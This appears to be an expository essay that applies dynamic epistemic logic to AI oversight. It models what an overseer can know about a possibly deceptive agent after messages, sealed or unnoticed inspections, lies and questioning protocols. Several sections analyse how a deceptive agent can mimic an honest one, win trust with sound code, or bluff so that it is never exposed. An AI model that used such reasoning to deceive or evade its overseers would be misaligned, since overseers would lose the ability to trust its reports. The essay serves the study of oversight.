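# What an overseer can come to know about an AI system through an interaction protocol

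## Possible worlds, knowledge and protocols

People learn about an AI system mostly by questioning it, testing its outputs and reading its logs. This is harder if the system may be deceiving them, because a deceptive system can often give the same answers as an honest one. The overseer is the person, institution or program trying to learn about the AI system, and the agent is the system itself. A protocol is the set of rules for who may send, test or observe what, and when. The question is what the overseer can know about the agent after they complete the protocol.

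Two theories bear on what an overseer can learn about an AI system through an interaction protocol. Dynamic epistemic logic is a family of logics that describe how the information of several parties changes after an event, such as a message or an observation. Epistemic game theory studies parties who choose their actions based on their motives and what they expect others to do, and it uses the logicians' notion of knowledge to describe those expectations. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists developed both theories for other purposes, and few studies apply either one directly to AI oversight.

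A small game from *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) shows the difference between them. Player a can end the game at once and collect 1, or hand the move to player b. Player b can then end it, which gives each of them 2, or hand the move back, in which case a chooses between 4 and 3 for itself. If a takes the 4, b gets only 1. The rules alone do not determine which option a would take. But if b knows that a prefers more to less, b can work out that a would take the 4, so b ends the game with 2. If a knows that b will reason like this, a passes the move at the start. Every step of the prediction depends on what the players want and what they know about each other's wants. If b is wrong about a's aims, the prediction fails, which is a worry when a is an AI system whose aims are in doubt.

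### Four possible worlds

Suppose an agent hands an overseer some code. The agent is either honest (h) or deceptive, and the code is either sound (s) or flawed. Each of the four combinations is a possible world, meaning a full description of how things might be in the respects that matter here. Baltag, van Ditmarsch and Moss (2009), in *Epistemic Logic and Information Update*, treat worlds as abstract objects that outsiders use to analyse a situation, without claiming that they are real or in anybody's head.

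```
               sound        flawed

honest          hs ---O--- hf
                |          |
                O          O
                |          |
deceptive       ds ---O--- df
```

A line marked O joins two worlds that the overseer cannot tell apart. The diagonals and a loop from each world to itself belong there too, but drawings usually leave them out. The agent has no lines because it knows whether it is honest and what it has handed over, so it can tell all four worlds apart. "Cannot tell apart" is slightly loose. As the textbook chapter *A Model for Knowledge* points out, a party may see that two worlds differ but lack the information to settle which is the actual one.

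An epistemic model consists of the worlds, a relation for each party that links the worlds it cannot tell apart, and a list of which basic facts hold in which world. The links then define knowledge:

K_O p is true in world w exactly when p is true in every world that O cannot tell apart from w.

K_A p works the same way, using the agent's links. The links form an equivalence relation, meaning that every world links to itself, links run in both directions, and two worlds linked through a third are also linked directly. *A Model for Knowledge* observes that this is always true when a party's information determines what it considers possible.

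Suppose the actual world is hs, the happy case, where h and s are both true. The overseer does not know that the code is sound, because it cannot rule out hf, where s is false, so K_O s is false. K_O h is also false, because the overseer cannot rule out ds, where h is false. The overseer's links join all four worlds, so K_O s and K_O h are false in every one of them.

The overseer knows that the agent knows whether the code is sound. To know whether s is to know s or to know that s is false, in symbols K_A s ∨ K_A ¬s. In hs and ds, the agent considers only the actual world possible, and s holds there, so K_A s is true. Likewise, K_A ¬s is true in hf and df, where s is false. The disjunction therefore holds in all four worlds, so K_O (K_A s ∨ K_A ¬s) is true. *A Model for Knowledge* has a similar example about the weather, and adds that the person who doesn't know the weather could find out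 by asking the other, provided the other is reliable. In the code example, this condition is close to h, which the overseer does not know.

Any guarantee about the exchange depends on assumptions about which worlds are possible. World hf belongs in the set because honesty concerns what the agent communicates and does not make its code good, and ds belongs because a deceptive agent may hand over good code, perhaps to win trust. An overseer who could justifiably rule out hf would know that h implies s, so a proof of honesty would also prove soundness.

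### Belief

Knowledge in this sense is never wrong, because every world links to itself and so K_O p can be true only where p is true. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, describe this as the main property philosophers use to distinguish knowledge from belief. Belief, written B_O, is defined the same way, except that its relation need not link the actual world to itself. The usual conditions on belief are that a party always considers at least one world possible and is right about what it does and does not believe.

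Suppose the overseer has worked with many honest agents and believes this one is honest too, so that from every world its belief relation leads only to hs and hf. If the actual world is df, B_O h is true but h is false. Introspection does not reveal the mistake, because it only tells the overseer that it believes h. K_O h is also false, and the overseer knows this, because under S5, the standard axiom system for knowledge, a party that does not know something knows that it does not know it. *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part I* uses both notions, with knowledge obeying S5 and belief open to being overturned by later evidence. A protocol that ends in K_O s rules out error about s, provided the epistemic model contains the actual world, whereas one that ends only in B_O s is as reliable as the overseer's grounds for believing s.

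### Common knowledge

A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In an epistemic model, p is common knowledge in w exactly when p holds in every world reachable from w along the parties' links, in any number of steps. From hs the overseer's links reach all four worlds in one step, so at the start the two parties have common knowledge of whatever is true in all four. This includes the facts that the agent knows whether s and that the overseer does not know s, so a deceptive agent knows the overseer cannot tell.

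It is hard to make new facts common knowledge. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with an old problem in which two generals will win only if they attack together, and can communicate only by a messenger whom the enemy may capture. General A sends word to attack at dawn. When the messenger arrives, B knows the plan, but A does not know that B knows. B's acknowledgement tells A this if it arrives, but B does not know whether it did. Each delivery adds at most one level of knowledge, so no finite number of deliveries produces common knowledge. Halpern and Moses prove more generally that communication cannot produce common knowledge when delivery is not guaranteed, and that a guaranteed simultaneous attack would require it.

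Their theorem concerns processors in a network. Two overseers that had to cut off an agent at the same instant, over an unreliable line, would face the generals' problem. Most oversight requires less knowledge. An overseer deciding whether to run the code needs only K_O s, not the levels above it.

### Runs and local states

The overseer's lines in the drawing above came from a story about who can tell what, whereas Halpern and Moses derive such lines from the protocol. A run is one possible complete execution, and a point is a run together with a time. At each point, every party has a local history, which consists of its initial state and the messages it has sent and received. A protocol maps a party's local history to the messages it sends next, so a party can act only on what it has observed. The system is the set of all runs that the protocol and its surroundings allow.

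A party's local state, or view, is whatever it retains of its history. Two points are indistinguishable to a party when its local state is the same at both. Points now serve as the worlds, so a party knows p at a point when p holds at every point of the system where its local state is the same. *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (2025) still uses this definition. *Joint Behavior and Common Belief* (2023) adds belief by giving each party a belief relation between points and defining B over it.

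Engineers had long talked this way informally. Halpern and Moses cite the common remark that a sender who receives an acknowledgement knows that its packet has arrived. By the definition, this is true if the packet arrived in every run in which the sender receives an acknowledgement. If the system also includes runs in which the receiver acknowledges packets it never got, the sender no longer knows, because its local state is the same in some of those runs as in runs where the packet arrived. Runs like these represent the possibility of deception, and because of them an overseer can lose knowledge even in a run where nobody deceives anyone.

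In the code example, what the overseer knows depends on what its local state includes. Suppose the local state includes the full text of the code, and soundness depends on the text alone. Then sound and flawed code put the overseer in different local states, so it knows whether the code is sound as soon as the file arrives, before reading any of it. This is an intended consequence of the definition. Halpern and Moses note that, on their account, a processor knows everything that follows from its view in the information-theoretic sense, however hard it would be to work out. The four-world model avoids this result by giving the overseer a coarser view, which records that a file arrived but not what it contains. Their framework permits this, since a view can be any function of the local history.

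The set of runs also limits which epistemic models can arise. *What Can Machines Know?* (Fagin, Halpern and Vardi 1986) describes two robots, Alice and Bob, who observe their surroundings and then exchange honest messages. Suppose Alice does not know whether p is true, but she knows that Bob knows p if it is true and does not know that p is false if it is false. The axioms of S5 permit this situation, but the robots cannot reach it. If p were false, Bob could truthfully say that he does not know p, and Alice would conclude that p is false. But neither robot knew this beforehand, and talking cannot create the knowledge. So p must be true. Alice can reason this way too, so she would know p, which contradicts the assumption that she does not.

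The argument fails if the robots can forget things or if p affects the communication itself, as when p is "the line between us is up". In either case, Alice can be in the supposedly impossible state. Someone modelling oversight therefore has to state, as premises, whether the overseer remembers its earlier audits and whether the agent can interfere with the channel.

### What it means to say that an AI system knows something

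In this framework, "the agent knows that its code is flawed" (K_A ¬s) means that the code is flawed at every point where the agent has its current local state. This is a claim about information, and it leaves open whether the agent is conscious, would admit the flaw or could put it into words. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi call this notion of knowledge external because a system's designer uses it to reason about the system, while the machine itself cannot use it to answer questions. In *Reasoning About Knowledge*, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) find it useful to ascribe knowledge even to wires.

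The definition also implies that every party knows all the logical consequences of what it knows. Philosophers have objected to this as an account of human knowledge. The 1986 paper replies that the axioms are uncontroversial for the external notion. That is fair, but an overseer wants knowledge it can act on. Baltag and colleagues argue that it is safer to assume an opponent already knows everything it could, but to allow for lapses in one's own knowledge or an ally's. The code example follows that advice. The agent's local state includes the code, so the agent knows whether the code is sound, while the overseer has only the coarse view.

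A less cautious modeller might allow for an agent that has missed its own bug. This requires four more worlds, copies of the first four with the same facts, in which the agent cannot tell sound code from flawed. If the overseer cannot rule the copies out, K_O (K_A s ∨ K_A ¬s) becomes false everywhere. World hs and its copy agree on h and s but are different worlds, because a world is defined partly by what the parties can tell apart. If the agent calls flawed code sound, it must be saying something it knows to be false in the original four worlds, but in the larger model it may have made an honest mistake.

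### From Hintikka to Plaza

Formal work on knowledge goes back at least to the logician Georg Henrik von Wright in the early 1950s. Jaakko Hintikka wrote the first book on the subject, *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), which uses consistent sets of sentences where later authors use worlds. *Simplicial Models for the Epistemic Logic of Faulty Agents* (2023) credits the structure of worlds and relations to work by Rudolf Carnap, Stig Kanger, Hintikka and Saul Kripke in the late 1950s and early 1960s. According to *Reasoning About Knowledge*, philosophers of the time mostly considered a single knower and argued about which axioms were right.

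Interest in what groups know came with the idea of common knowledge. The philosopher David Lewis analyzed common knowledge in a 1969 book on conventions, arguing that a rule such as stopping at a red light is a convention only if the members of the society have common knowledge of it. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann gave the idea a mathematical form in which each party's information divides the possible states into cells, each containing states the party cannot tell apart. This division is another way to express the earlier equivalence relation. Aumann proved that if two people start from the same probabilities and have common knowledge of the probabilities they now assign to an event, those probabilities must be equal. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) credits John McCarthy with showing in 1978 that common knowledge matters to AI, and Halpern and Moses with doing the same for distributed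 computing. Halpern and Moses first presented their paper at a conference in 1984.

In the work on runs, knowledge changes over time within a fixed system. Plaza's public announcement logic (1989), which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* names as the first dynamic epistemic logic, instead lets an announcement change the epistemic model itself. The announcement removes every world in which the announced sentence is false. In the code example, announcing s would remove hf and df, and the overseer would then know that the code is sound. This result depends on the assumption, stressed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016), that announcements are true and that everybody accepts them without question. Alexandru Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Sławomir Solecki later generalised Plaza's method with event models, which describe the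 events that may be happening and who can tell them apart.

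## Writing messages and tests as events

A message or test may let an overseer rule out some worlds. The simplest case is Plaza's public announcement. Suppose a trusted auditor tells the overseer and the agent, in each other's hearing, that the code is sound. This leaves the worlds hs and ds, which the overseer still cannot tell apart, so it does not learn whether the agent is honest.

Logicians write [φ!]ψ for "after the public announcement of φ, ψ is true". The truth clause is:

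The formula [φ!]ψ is true in a world w exactly when either φ is false in w, or ψ is true in w after we delete every world where φ is false.

The part about φ being false is there because announcements are assumed to be true. In hf nobody can truthfully announce s, so every formula that starts with [s!] is true there, including both [s!]K_O s and [s!]¬K_O s. These formulas therefore can't describe what happens when an agent calls flawed code sound, because lying needs a different kind of update.

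Reduction axioms turn a question about the model after an announcement into a question about the model before it. The one for knowledge is:

[φ!]K_O ψ ↔ (φ → K_O [φ!]ψ)

In words, the overseer will know ψ after a true announcement of φ exactly when it already knows that ψ would be true after any true announcement of φ. Take φ to be s and ψ to be h. Announcements do not change basic facts, so [s!]h amounts to s → h, and [s!]K_O h amounts to s → K_O(s → h). In hs the overseer does not know that s implies h, because it cannot rule out ds. So the auditor's announcement would not reveal whether the agent is honest, and anyone can work this out from the original four worlds before the auditor speaks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, one can use the axioms to remove announcements from any formula that does not mention common knowledge.

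### True announcements that make themselves false

Suppose the auditor says instead, "The code is sound, and the overseer does not know it." In symbols this is s ∧ ¬K_O s, which is true in hs and ds and false in hf and df. The announcement therefore deletes hf and df, just as announcing s would. The overseer knows s in the two remaining worlds, so the second half of the sentence is now false. The auditor therefore cannot truthfully repeat the sentence, although it was true when first said.

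Philosophers call sentences of this form Moore sentences. Because of them, a record of messages that were all true when sent may contain some that are no longer true. Messages about the code alone stay true. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a more general test, due to Hans van Ditmarsch and Barteld Kooi: a sentence always stays true after it is announced if it is built from basic facts and their negations using "and", "or", "knows" and "it is common knowledge that". A sentence may become false when announced if it claims that somebody does not know something.

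If a sentence always remains true after it is publicly announced, announcing it also makes it common knowledge. The two generals could not achieve this with a messenger. A public announcement does it in one step because the model assumes that everybody hears the announcement and that this is common knowledge too. An overseer that models a message as a public announcement therefore assumes a perfect channel.

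Admissions of ignorance can carry information about facts. *The Logic of Public Announcements, Common Knowledge, and Private Suspicions* (Baltag, Moss and Solecki, 1999) uses a version of a well-known puzzle in which two children have dirty faces and a third is clean. Each child sees the others' faces but not their own, and all know that at least one is dirty, which gives seven possible worlds. The two dirty children announce that they do not know whether they are dirty. This deletes the two worlds in which one of them is the only dirty child, since that child would have seen two clean faces and known. Both can now infer that they are dirty. When they announce that they know, only the actual world remains, and the third child learns that they are clean.

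### Event models and the product update

A public announcement reaches everybody, but event models can also describe events that only some parties observe, such as an overseer reading a file while the agent is busy with something else. An event model consists of the events that may be happening, a relation for each party linking the events that party cannot tell apart, and a precondition for each event, a sentence that must be true for the event to happen. For an inspection that never errs, the events are pass, with precondition s, and fail, with precondition ¬s.

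The product update combines an event model with an epistemic model:

- The new worlds are the pairs (w, e) in which the precondition of event e is true in world w.
- A party cannot tell (w, e) from (v, f) exactly when it cannot tell w from v and cannot tell e from f.
- The basic facts in (w, e) are the same as in w.

A party's uncertainty after the update thus comes from its earlier uncertainty about the world and its uncertainty about what has just happened. Public announcement is the special case with a single event that everyone recognises. A modeller can write a protocol with several steps as a series of event models, or as a single event model whose events are sequences of the original events.

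Events in this framework leave basic facts unchanged, so an inspection cannot change the code. If the agent patches its code when it sees an inspector coming, the modeller needs an extension in which events can change facts. An overseer that revokes a permission changes what the agent can do as well as what it knows. *I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) develops a logic for such updates.

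### Three inspections

Suppose the actual world is hs and the overseer runs the inspection that never errs. Pass can happen in hs and ds, and fail can happen in hf and df, so the product update gives four pairs: (hs, pass), (ds, pass), (hf, fail) and (df, fail). The overseer sees the result, so it can tell the two pass pairs from the two fail pairs. In (hs, pass), it knows the code is sound but not whether the agent is honest.

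In the **open inspection**, the agent also sees the result. It considers only (hs, pass) possible, and K_O s is true there, so the agent knows that the overseer knows the code is sound. The overseer knows that the agent knows this, and s is common knowledge between them.

**The sealed inspection.** The agent now sees that the overseer is inspecting the code but does not see the result, so the event model links pass and fail for the agent. The updated model is still exactly the same as for the open inspection. To confuse (hs, pass) with (hf, fail), the agent would have to confuse hs with hf, and it cannot, because it knows what it handed over. It knows that the code is sound and that the inspection never errs, so it can work out the result and therefore what the overseer knows.

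Hiding an inspection's result from the agent matters if the agent may have missed a bug in its own code. In the eight-world model that allows for this, suppose the agent cannot tell whether its code is sound. After an open inspection, both the agent and the overseer know whether it is. After a sealed inspection, the agent knows that the overseer knows, but still does not know whether the code is sound. The overseer does not know whether the agent could predict the result.

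The inspection might also miss flaws. We can model this by changing the precondition of pass from s to ⊤, a sentence that is always true, so that flawed code can pass too. If the code fails, the overseer knows that it is flawed, but a pass rules out no worlds, so the overseer learns nothing about s from it. A pass does make it more likely that the code is sound, but these models contain no probabilities and represent only what is possible. If the actual world is hf and the agent knows this, then after a sealed inspection the agent cannot tell (hf, pass) from (hf, fail), so it does not know whether the overseer has found the flaw.

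**The unnoticed inspection.** Return to hs and the inspection that never errs, and add a third event, none, for the case where no inspection takes place. Its precondition is ⊤. The overseer can tell all three events apart. The agent believes that none is happening whichever event occurs, so its arrows lead from pass, fail and none to none. The product update gives eight pairs:

```
(hs,pass) --O-- (ds,pass)       (hf,fail) --O-- (df,fail)
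    |               |               |               |
    A               A               A               A
    v               v               v               v
(hs,none) --O-- (ds,none) --O-- (hf,none) --O-- (df,none)
```

The drawing leaves out loops and the overseer's remaining links in the bottom row, where the overseer cannot tell the four pairs apart. In the actual world, (hs, pass), the overseer knows s. The agent's arrow leads to (hs, none), where the overseer does not know s. So the agent wrongly believes that the overseer does not know the code is sound (B_A ¬K_O s). The agent has the same false belief in (ds, pass), the only other world the overseer considers possible, so the overseer knows that the agent believes this.

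Here the agent's relation represents belief, because it does not link the actual world to itself. It also rests on the assumption that a party who misses an event carries on as if nothing had happened. Belardinelli and Bolander (2023), in *Attention! Dynamic Epistemic Logic Models of (In)attentive Agents*, defend a similar assumption for people. They cite an experiment in which about half the people counting passes in a basketball video failed to see a person in a gorilla costume walk through the players. People who miss something like this often believe that it did not happen, rather than merely being unsure. An AI agent that receives a timestamped record of every access to its files may be much less likely to make this mistake.

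### Choosing events and links

Most of the work in building an event model is deciding which events to include. Leaving one out gives somebody knowledge they should not have. Suppose real inspections sometimes pass flawed code, but the modeller still gives *pass* the precondition *s*. After a pass, the overseer in the model knows that the code is sound, even if the real code is flawed. The mistake may become apparent later, when the code fails in a way that only flawed code could. None of the worlds the overseer still considers possible allows for such a failure, because the model has no pair in which flawed code passed.

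In the unnoticed inspection, the agent is certain that nothing happened. If the agent instead wonders whether there has been an inspection, the model needs different links, so that the agent cannot tell pass, fail and none apart. *Dynamic Proof Theory for Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) has an example with the same three preconditions, in which Anne may or may not have read a letter. With these links, the agent in hs cannot tell (hs, pass) from (hs, none). It does not know whether the overseer knows that the code is sound, but it has no false belief about the overseer.

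Baltag, Moss and Solecki also describe a mixed case, in which a child pretends to be asleep and suspects that the other two have been talking, while they believe she heard nothing. Their model grows from seven worlds to 24 because it must include what happened, what the child suspects and what the talkers think she believes. An overseer that wrongly thinks its inspection went unnoticed is in the talkers' position, and the model of the unnoticed inspection does not include the possibility that the overseer is wrong.

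The choice between knowledge and belief matters most when a party is surprised. Suppose that, after the unnoticed inspection, the overseer publicly announces that it knows the code is sound. This deletes (hs, none), where the overseer did not know it, but that was the only world the agent considered possible. The agent now considers no world possible and so, by the definition of belief, believes every sentence, including contradictions. Baltag, Moss and Solecki found the same anomaly with a child who really is asleep while the others talk.

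When a party's links represent knowledge, an update cannot leave it with no possible worlds. A theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia implies that if the party's links are equivalence relations in both the epistemic model and the event model, they remain so after the update, so every world stays linked to itself. Belief has no such general guarantee. A party left with no possible worlds is a sign that the modeller had it rule out something that then happened.

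*Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Belardinelli and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who believes she locked her office door and then hears from a colleague she trusts that it was open. The standard update leaves her with inconsistent beliefs. An overseer whose arrows go only to hs and hf believes its agent is honest, and an announcement that the agent is deceptive would make the overseer's beliefs inconsistent too.

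The usual remedy is to rank worlds by plausibility and say that a party believes whatever is true in the most plausible ones. The overseer can then treat deception as unlikely without ruling it out, and change its ranking when evidence arrives. But if an auditor says only that the agent might be deceptive, a sensible overseer might stop believing that the agent is honest without forming any new belief about the facts. Belardinelli and Zhang prove that, in a precise sense, plausibility models cannot represent this change, and they propose an update that adds worlds to those a party considers possible. Auditors seem to give such warnings often enough that a modeller should know the standard tools do not handle them.

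### The objection that everyone knows the event model

In the unnoticed inspection, the overseer knows that the agent missed it. This knowledge comes from the arrows that the modeller drew for the agent, not from anything the overseer observed.

Nalls and Bjorndahl (2017), in *Endogenizing Epistemic Actions*, argue that this is a general defect. An event model can represent uncertainty about which event is happening, but the model itself is "effectively common knowledge" among the parties. In their example, Anne and Bob do not know whether a company policy has passed, and Carl tells them in French. Bob speaks French and Anne does not. The obvious event model has two events, Carl saying that the policy passed and Carl saying that it did not. Bob can tell them apart and Anne cannot. After the update, Bob knows whether the policy passed and Anne does not, as expected. But Anne also knows that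 Bob knows, and Bob knows that Anne does not, although nothing in the example specified that either knew which languages the other speaks.

The modeller can repair this by adding worlds where Bob does not speak French and a third event in which Carl speaks and Bob does not understand. This works for the original story, but if Anne does speak French, the third event must split in two so that she still learns whether the policy passed. If Bob is also unsure whether Anne speaks French, the model needs eight worlds and still more events. Nalls and Bjorndahl object that these events now describe what the listeners can understand, which the epistemic model should already contain, rather than what Carl does.

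They propose letting the events a party can tell apart depend on the world. Each party j has a relation f_j(w) on events for each world w. After the update, j cannot tell (w, e) from (v, f) exactly when it cannot tell w from v and f_j(w) links e and f. They also require f_j to be the same in any two worlds that j cannot tell apart, so every party knows which events it can distinguish. An ordinary event model is the special case in which f_j is the same in every world.

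This is useful for the code example. Suppose the overseer does not know whether the agent can read the inspection log. Each of the four worlds then splits into two, one where the agent can read the log and one where it cannot. The overseer cannot tell any of the eight worlds apart, while the agent can. The only events are pass and fail, and the inspection may miss flaws. The agent can tell pass from fail only in worlds where it can read the log. If the code is flawed and the inspection fails it, the overseer knows about the flaw but does not know whether the agent knows that the overseer knows. An ordinary event model would require the modeller to decide in advance whether the agent can read the log, or to add separate events for each case.

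The objection concerns how hard event models are to build, partly because of their size, more than what they can describe. Belardinelli and Bolander start from an earlier event model for an announcement that some parties may not notice. It needs separate events for every combination of attentive and inattentive parties, so n parties require 2^(n+1) + 1 events. An overseer and one agent require nine, and ten parties require 2,049. In *A Logic of General Attention Using Edge-Conditioned Event Models*, Belardinelli, Bolander and Watzl (2025) attach conditions to the links between events, so that a party confuses two events only if certain sentences are true. They prove that such models can describe exactly what ordinary event models can, and are sometimes exponentially smaller.

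Epistemic models face a similar objection even before any event occurs. Artemov (2016) argues in *Knowing the Model* that the standard framework tacitly assumes that the parties have a form of common knowledge of the model. Under this assumption, a deceptive agent in the code example knows exactly which worlds the overseer has considered.

### Updates that outsiders cannot detect

*Consistent update synthesis via privatized beliefs* (Schlögl, Kuznets and Cignarale, 2026) takes up both objections for private messages between computers. Its procedure starts from a goal, such as "the overseer believes s", and builds an event model to achieve it. The updated model has separate groups of worlds for what each party believes, what it believes about the others, and so on as far as the goal requires.

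For the goal B_O s and actual world hs, their construction gives seven worlds. One is the actual world. Two more, copies of hs and ds, represent what the overseer now considers possible. The last four are a copy of the original model and represent everything the agent believes. The overseer now believes that the code is sound, and the agent's beliefs, including those about the overseer, are unchanged. They prove that the update never changes a party's beliefs unless the goal aims to change them, and that it makes the overseer's beliefs inconsistent only if the overseer had already ruled out s.

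In the paper's example, one of three brothers tricks another about what the third thinks is the answer to an exam question. The listener changes his mind about what his brothers believe but keeps his own view of the answer, and the other two brothers' beliefs do not change. An ordinary private message would have left the listener believing every statement, including contradictions, because he had started out certain that none of the three knew the answer.

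Schlögl and colleagues also keep models small by defining a version of the product update that never creates worlds unreachable from the actual one. The ordinary product update doubles the number of worlds in the model of the unnoticed inspection each time the overseer repeats it, so ten inspections turn four worlds into 4,096. Only six of these matter, because no chain of links leads from the actual world to the others.

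But the construction cannot give an overseer a guarantee, because no party in it considers the actual world itself possible, only copies that may or may not match it. The overseer's belief in s is correct in the example, but the model cannot make it knowledge (K_O s). The procedure also handles only goals that add definite beliefs. It cannot make a party less certain, and it cannot take "the overseer believes s or believes ¬s" as a goal, so the modeller has to specify the result of an inspection in advance. The proof that the agent notices nothing applies only to the model. If the actual inspection slows down the agent's server or leaves an entry in a log the agent can read, the modeller has chosen the wrong update.

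## Allowing for an agent that may lie

If an agent may say that flawed code is sound, the modeller needs separate events for an honest statement and a lie, with links that show whether the overseer can tell them apart.

### Three events behind one message

An agent that says "the code is sound" may believe this, believe the opposite or have no belief either way. Van Ditmarsch (2011), in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, treats these cases as three different events:

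- truth, with precondition B_A s
- lie, with precondition B_A ¬s
- bluff, with precondition ¬B_A s ∧ ¬B_A ¬s

The preconditions concern only what the speaker believes. If an agent wrongly believes its code is sound, its announcement that the code is sound is truthful but false. Philosophers since Augustine have usually also required that a liar intend to deceive. Van Ditmarsch leaves intentions out, and game theory deals with an agent's reasons for lying.

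The agent knows which of the three events is happening. The overseer hears the same words each time, so its links depend on how much it trusts the agent:

```
trusting overseer:    bluff --O--> truth <--O-- lie

wary overseer:        bluff ---O--- truth ---O--- lie
```

The drawing leaves out loops and the wary overseer's link between bluff and lie. The trusting overseer assumes every announcement is truthful, while the wary one cannot rule out any of the three events.

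Suppose the actual world is df, where the agent is deceptive and the code is flawed, and the agent tells a trusting overseer that the code is sound. After the product update, the overseer's arrows lead only to hs and ds, each paired with truth. The overseer now wrongly believes that the code is sound, and it also believes that the agent believes this. The agent still knows that the code is flawed, and it knows that the overseer believes the lie. But the overseer does not come to believe that the agent is honest, because a deceptive agent can also tell the truth, as in ds.

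*On the Logic of Lying*, an earlier paper by van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues, treats the speaker as an outside observer who does not appear in the epistemic model. This works for an outside speaker, but not for a liar whose own beliefs matter. Suppose an outside speaker falsely announces, "The agent believes that the code is sound." Everyone in the model accepts this, including the agent. But the agent knew that it believed the opposite, so it now considers no world possible. Van Ditmarsch's later model avoids this problem by changing only the listener's arrows, not the speaker's.

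### What "sound" tells a wary overseer

A wary overseer can learn something from the agent's statement if it knows how honest and deceptive agents differ in what they say. Assume that an honest agent says "sound" only when the code is sound, and that a deceptive agent may say it in any case. The agent can then say "sound" in hs, ds and df, but not in hf. Hearing the message therefore deletes one world:

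```
               sound        flawed

honest          hs
                |
                O
                |
deceptive       ds ---O--- df
```

The overseer cannot tell the three remaining worlds apart. In each of them, the agent is deceptive or the code is sound, so the overseer knows that if the agent is honest, the code is sound (K_O(h → s)). It does not know h or s, because both are false in df.

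The wary overseer's event model gives the same result if the lie has the extra precondition ¬h. The agent knows whether its code is sound, so it never bluffs, and the update leaves (hs, truth), (ds, truth) and (df, lie). Without the extra precondition, (hf, lie) would also remain and the overseer would learn nothing about s or h, so everything it learns from the message depends on the assumption that an honest agent will not lie.

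Now the overseer runs the inspection that never errs. If the code passes, the worlds hs and ds remain, so the overseer knows that the code is sound but not whether the agent is honest. The inspection alone would have left the same two worlds, so in this case the agent's statement has added no information.

If the code fails, only df remains, and the overseer knows that the agent is deceptive. The agent's statement helps in this case, because inspection alone would also have left hf. By asking before inspecting, the overseer can therefore sometimes learn that an agent is deceptive, but can never learn that it is honest.

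More rounds do not change this. Suppose the agent hands over a hundred programs, calls each one sound, and every one passes inspection. The overseer still cannot rule out that a deceptive agent wrote a hundred sound programs. A deceptive agent can say anything an honest one can, so no record of statements and code inspections can establish h, though a hundred passes may make honesty more likely. This follows from the assumptions of the example and is not a finding about real AI systems.

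A failed inspection proves deception only if we also assume that the inspection never fails sound code and that the agent cannot make an honest mistake. Without the first assumption, (hs, fail) would remain possible too. Van Ditmarsch distinguishes a lie from a mistake by what the listener knows. The overseer recognises a lie if it knows that the agent knew the code was flawed (K_O K_A ¬s), and a mistake if it knows that the code is flawed but the agent believed otherwise (K_O(¬s ∧ B_A s)).

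The four-world model doesn't include honest mistakes. If we add a world where an honest agent wrongly believes that its flawed code is sound, that agent can say "sound" without lying, and the overseer can no longer conclude from a failed inspection that the agent is deceptive. The overseer then learns from the message only that if the agent is honest, it believes the code is sound. Logicians express this reading with an operator called hope.

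If an agent cannot tell whether its code is sound, saying "sound" would be a bluff, and an honest agent would presumably not do it. If the overseer hears "sound" and then finds a flaw, it knows that the agent is deceptive but not whether the agent lied or bluffed. The overseer could instead ask, "Do you believe that the code is sound?" An unsure agent that says yes knows that its answer is false, since by assumption it knows its own beliefs. By the definitions this is a lie, although van Ditmarsch would prefer to call it a bluff too.

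### Questions for an agent with a fixed rule

So far, the deceptive agent has been free to say anything. An overseer can learn more from an agent that follows a stricter rule. Fenrong Liu and Yanjing Wang developed a logic in which every speaker has a type, a rule for when the speaker may say something. Game theorists use "type" more broadly, for everything private about a player. A university handout in Russian, *Динамическая эпистемическая логика для «Рыцарей» и «Лжецов»* (2017), sets out Liu and Wang's definitions. A truth-teller may say φ only if φ is true, a liar only if φ is false, and a bluffer at any time. Listeners who hear φ keep as possible only the worlds in which the speaker's type permits saying it.

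The deceptive agent in the code example is a bluffer in this sense, free to say what it likes whether or not it has a belief. Replacing it with a liar changes the result:

| Deceptive agent's rule | Worlds left after "sound" | If the code then passes | If the code then fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluffer: may always say it | hs, ds, df | hs, ds | df |
| Liar: says it only if it is false | hs, df | hs | df |

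If the only alternative to an honest agent is a liar that has to give wrong answers, passing a single check establishes that the agent is honest. The check does not require an inspection, because the overseer can ask a question whose answer it already knows, such as whether the file contains any text.

An overseer can also learn whether the code is sound without learning whether the agent is a truth-teller or a liar. It can ask, "If I asked you whether the code is sound, would you say yes?" Suppose the code is sound. A truth-teller would say yes if asked directly, so it says yes to this question too. A liar would say no if asked directly, so the true answer to this question is no, and the liar says yes. If the code is flawed, both say no. Vallstrom (2022), in *A logical treatment of noise*, proves that questions of this form work even when the overseer does not know which of the agent's two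 possible answers means yes.

The method depends on the liar following its rule for every question, including questions about its own answers. An agent that chooses its answers freely can say yes or no to the longer question regardless of the state of the code. Human interrogators may catch such a liar in a contradiction, but van Ditmarsch models speakers as perfectly rational and able to remember every lie without effort, so a method that works against them does not rely on the liar making a mistake.

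The handout also defines a careful liar, which makes a statement only if it knows that the statement is false and that someone in the group doesn't know this. After an open inspection has found the flaw, a careful liar can no longer call the code sound. What a careful liar says depends on what it knows about the overseer, so an overseer that has announced its results cannot test the liar by asking about those results.

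Questioning several agents helps only if enough of them are reliable. Vallstrom considers n gods who know each other's types. Some answer at random, and the rest are reliable in the sense that each always lies or always tells the truth. He proves that a questioner can identify every god's type if and only if there are fewer random gods than reliable ones. The questioner asks one god about each of the others until it calls one random. At least one of these two gods must be random, because a reliable god's answer would correctly identify the other as random. Setting both aside therefore removes at most one reliable god and leaves the reliable gods in the majority. Repeating this yields a reliable god who can identify the rest.

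The method fails when there are as many agents that may lie as there are truth-tellers. Suppose one of two agents is a truth-teller and the other may say anything. The second agent can also claim to be the truth-teller and answer every other question as a truth-teller would if the roles were reversed, so the overseer cannot tell which is which.

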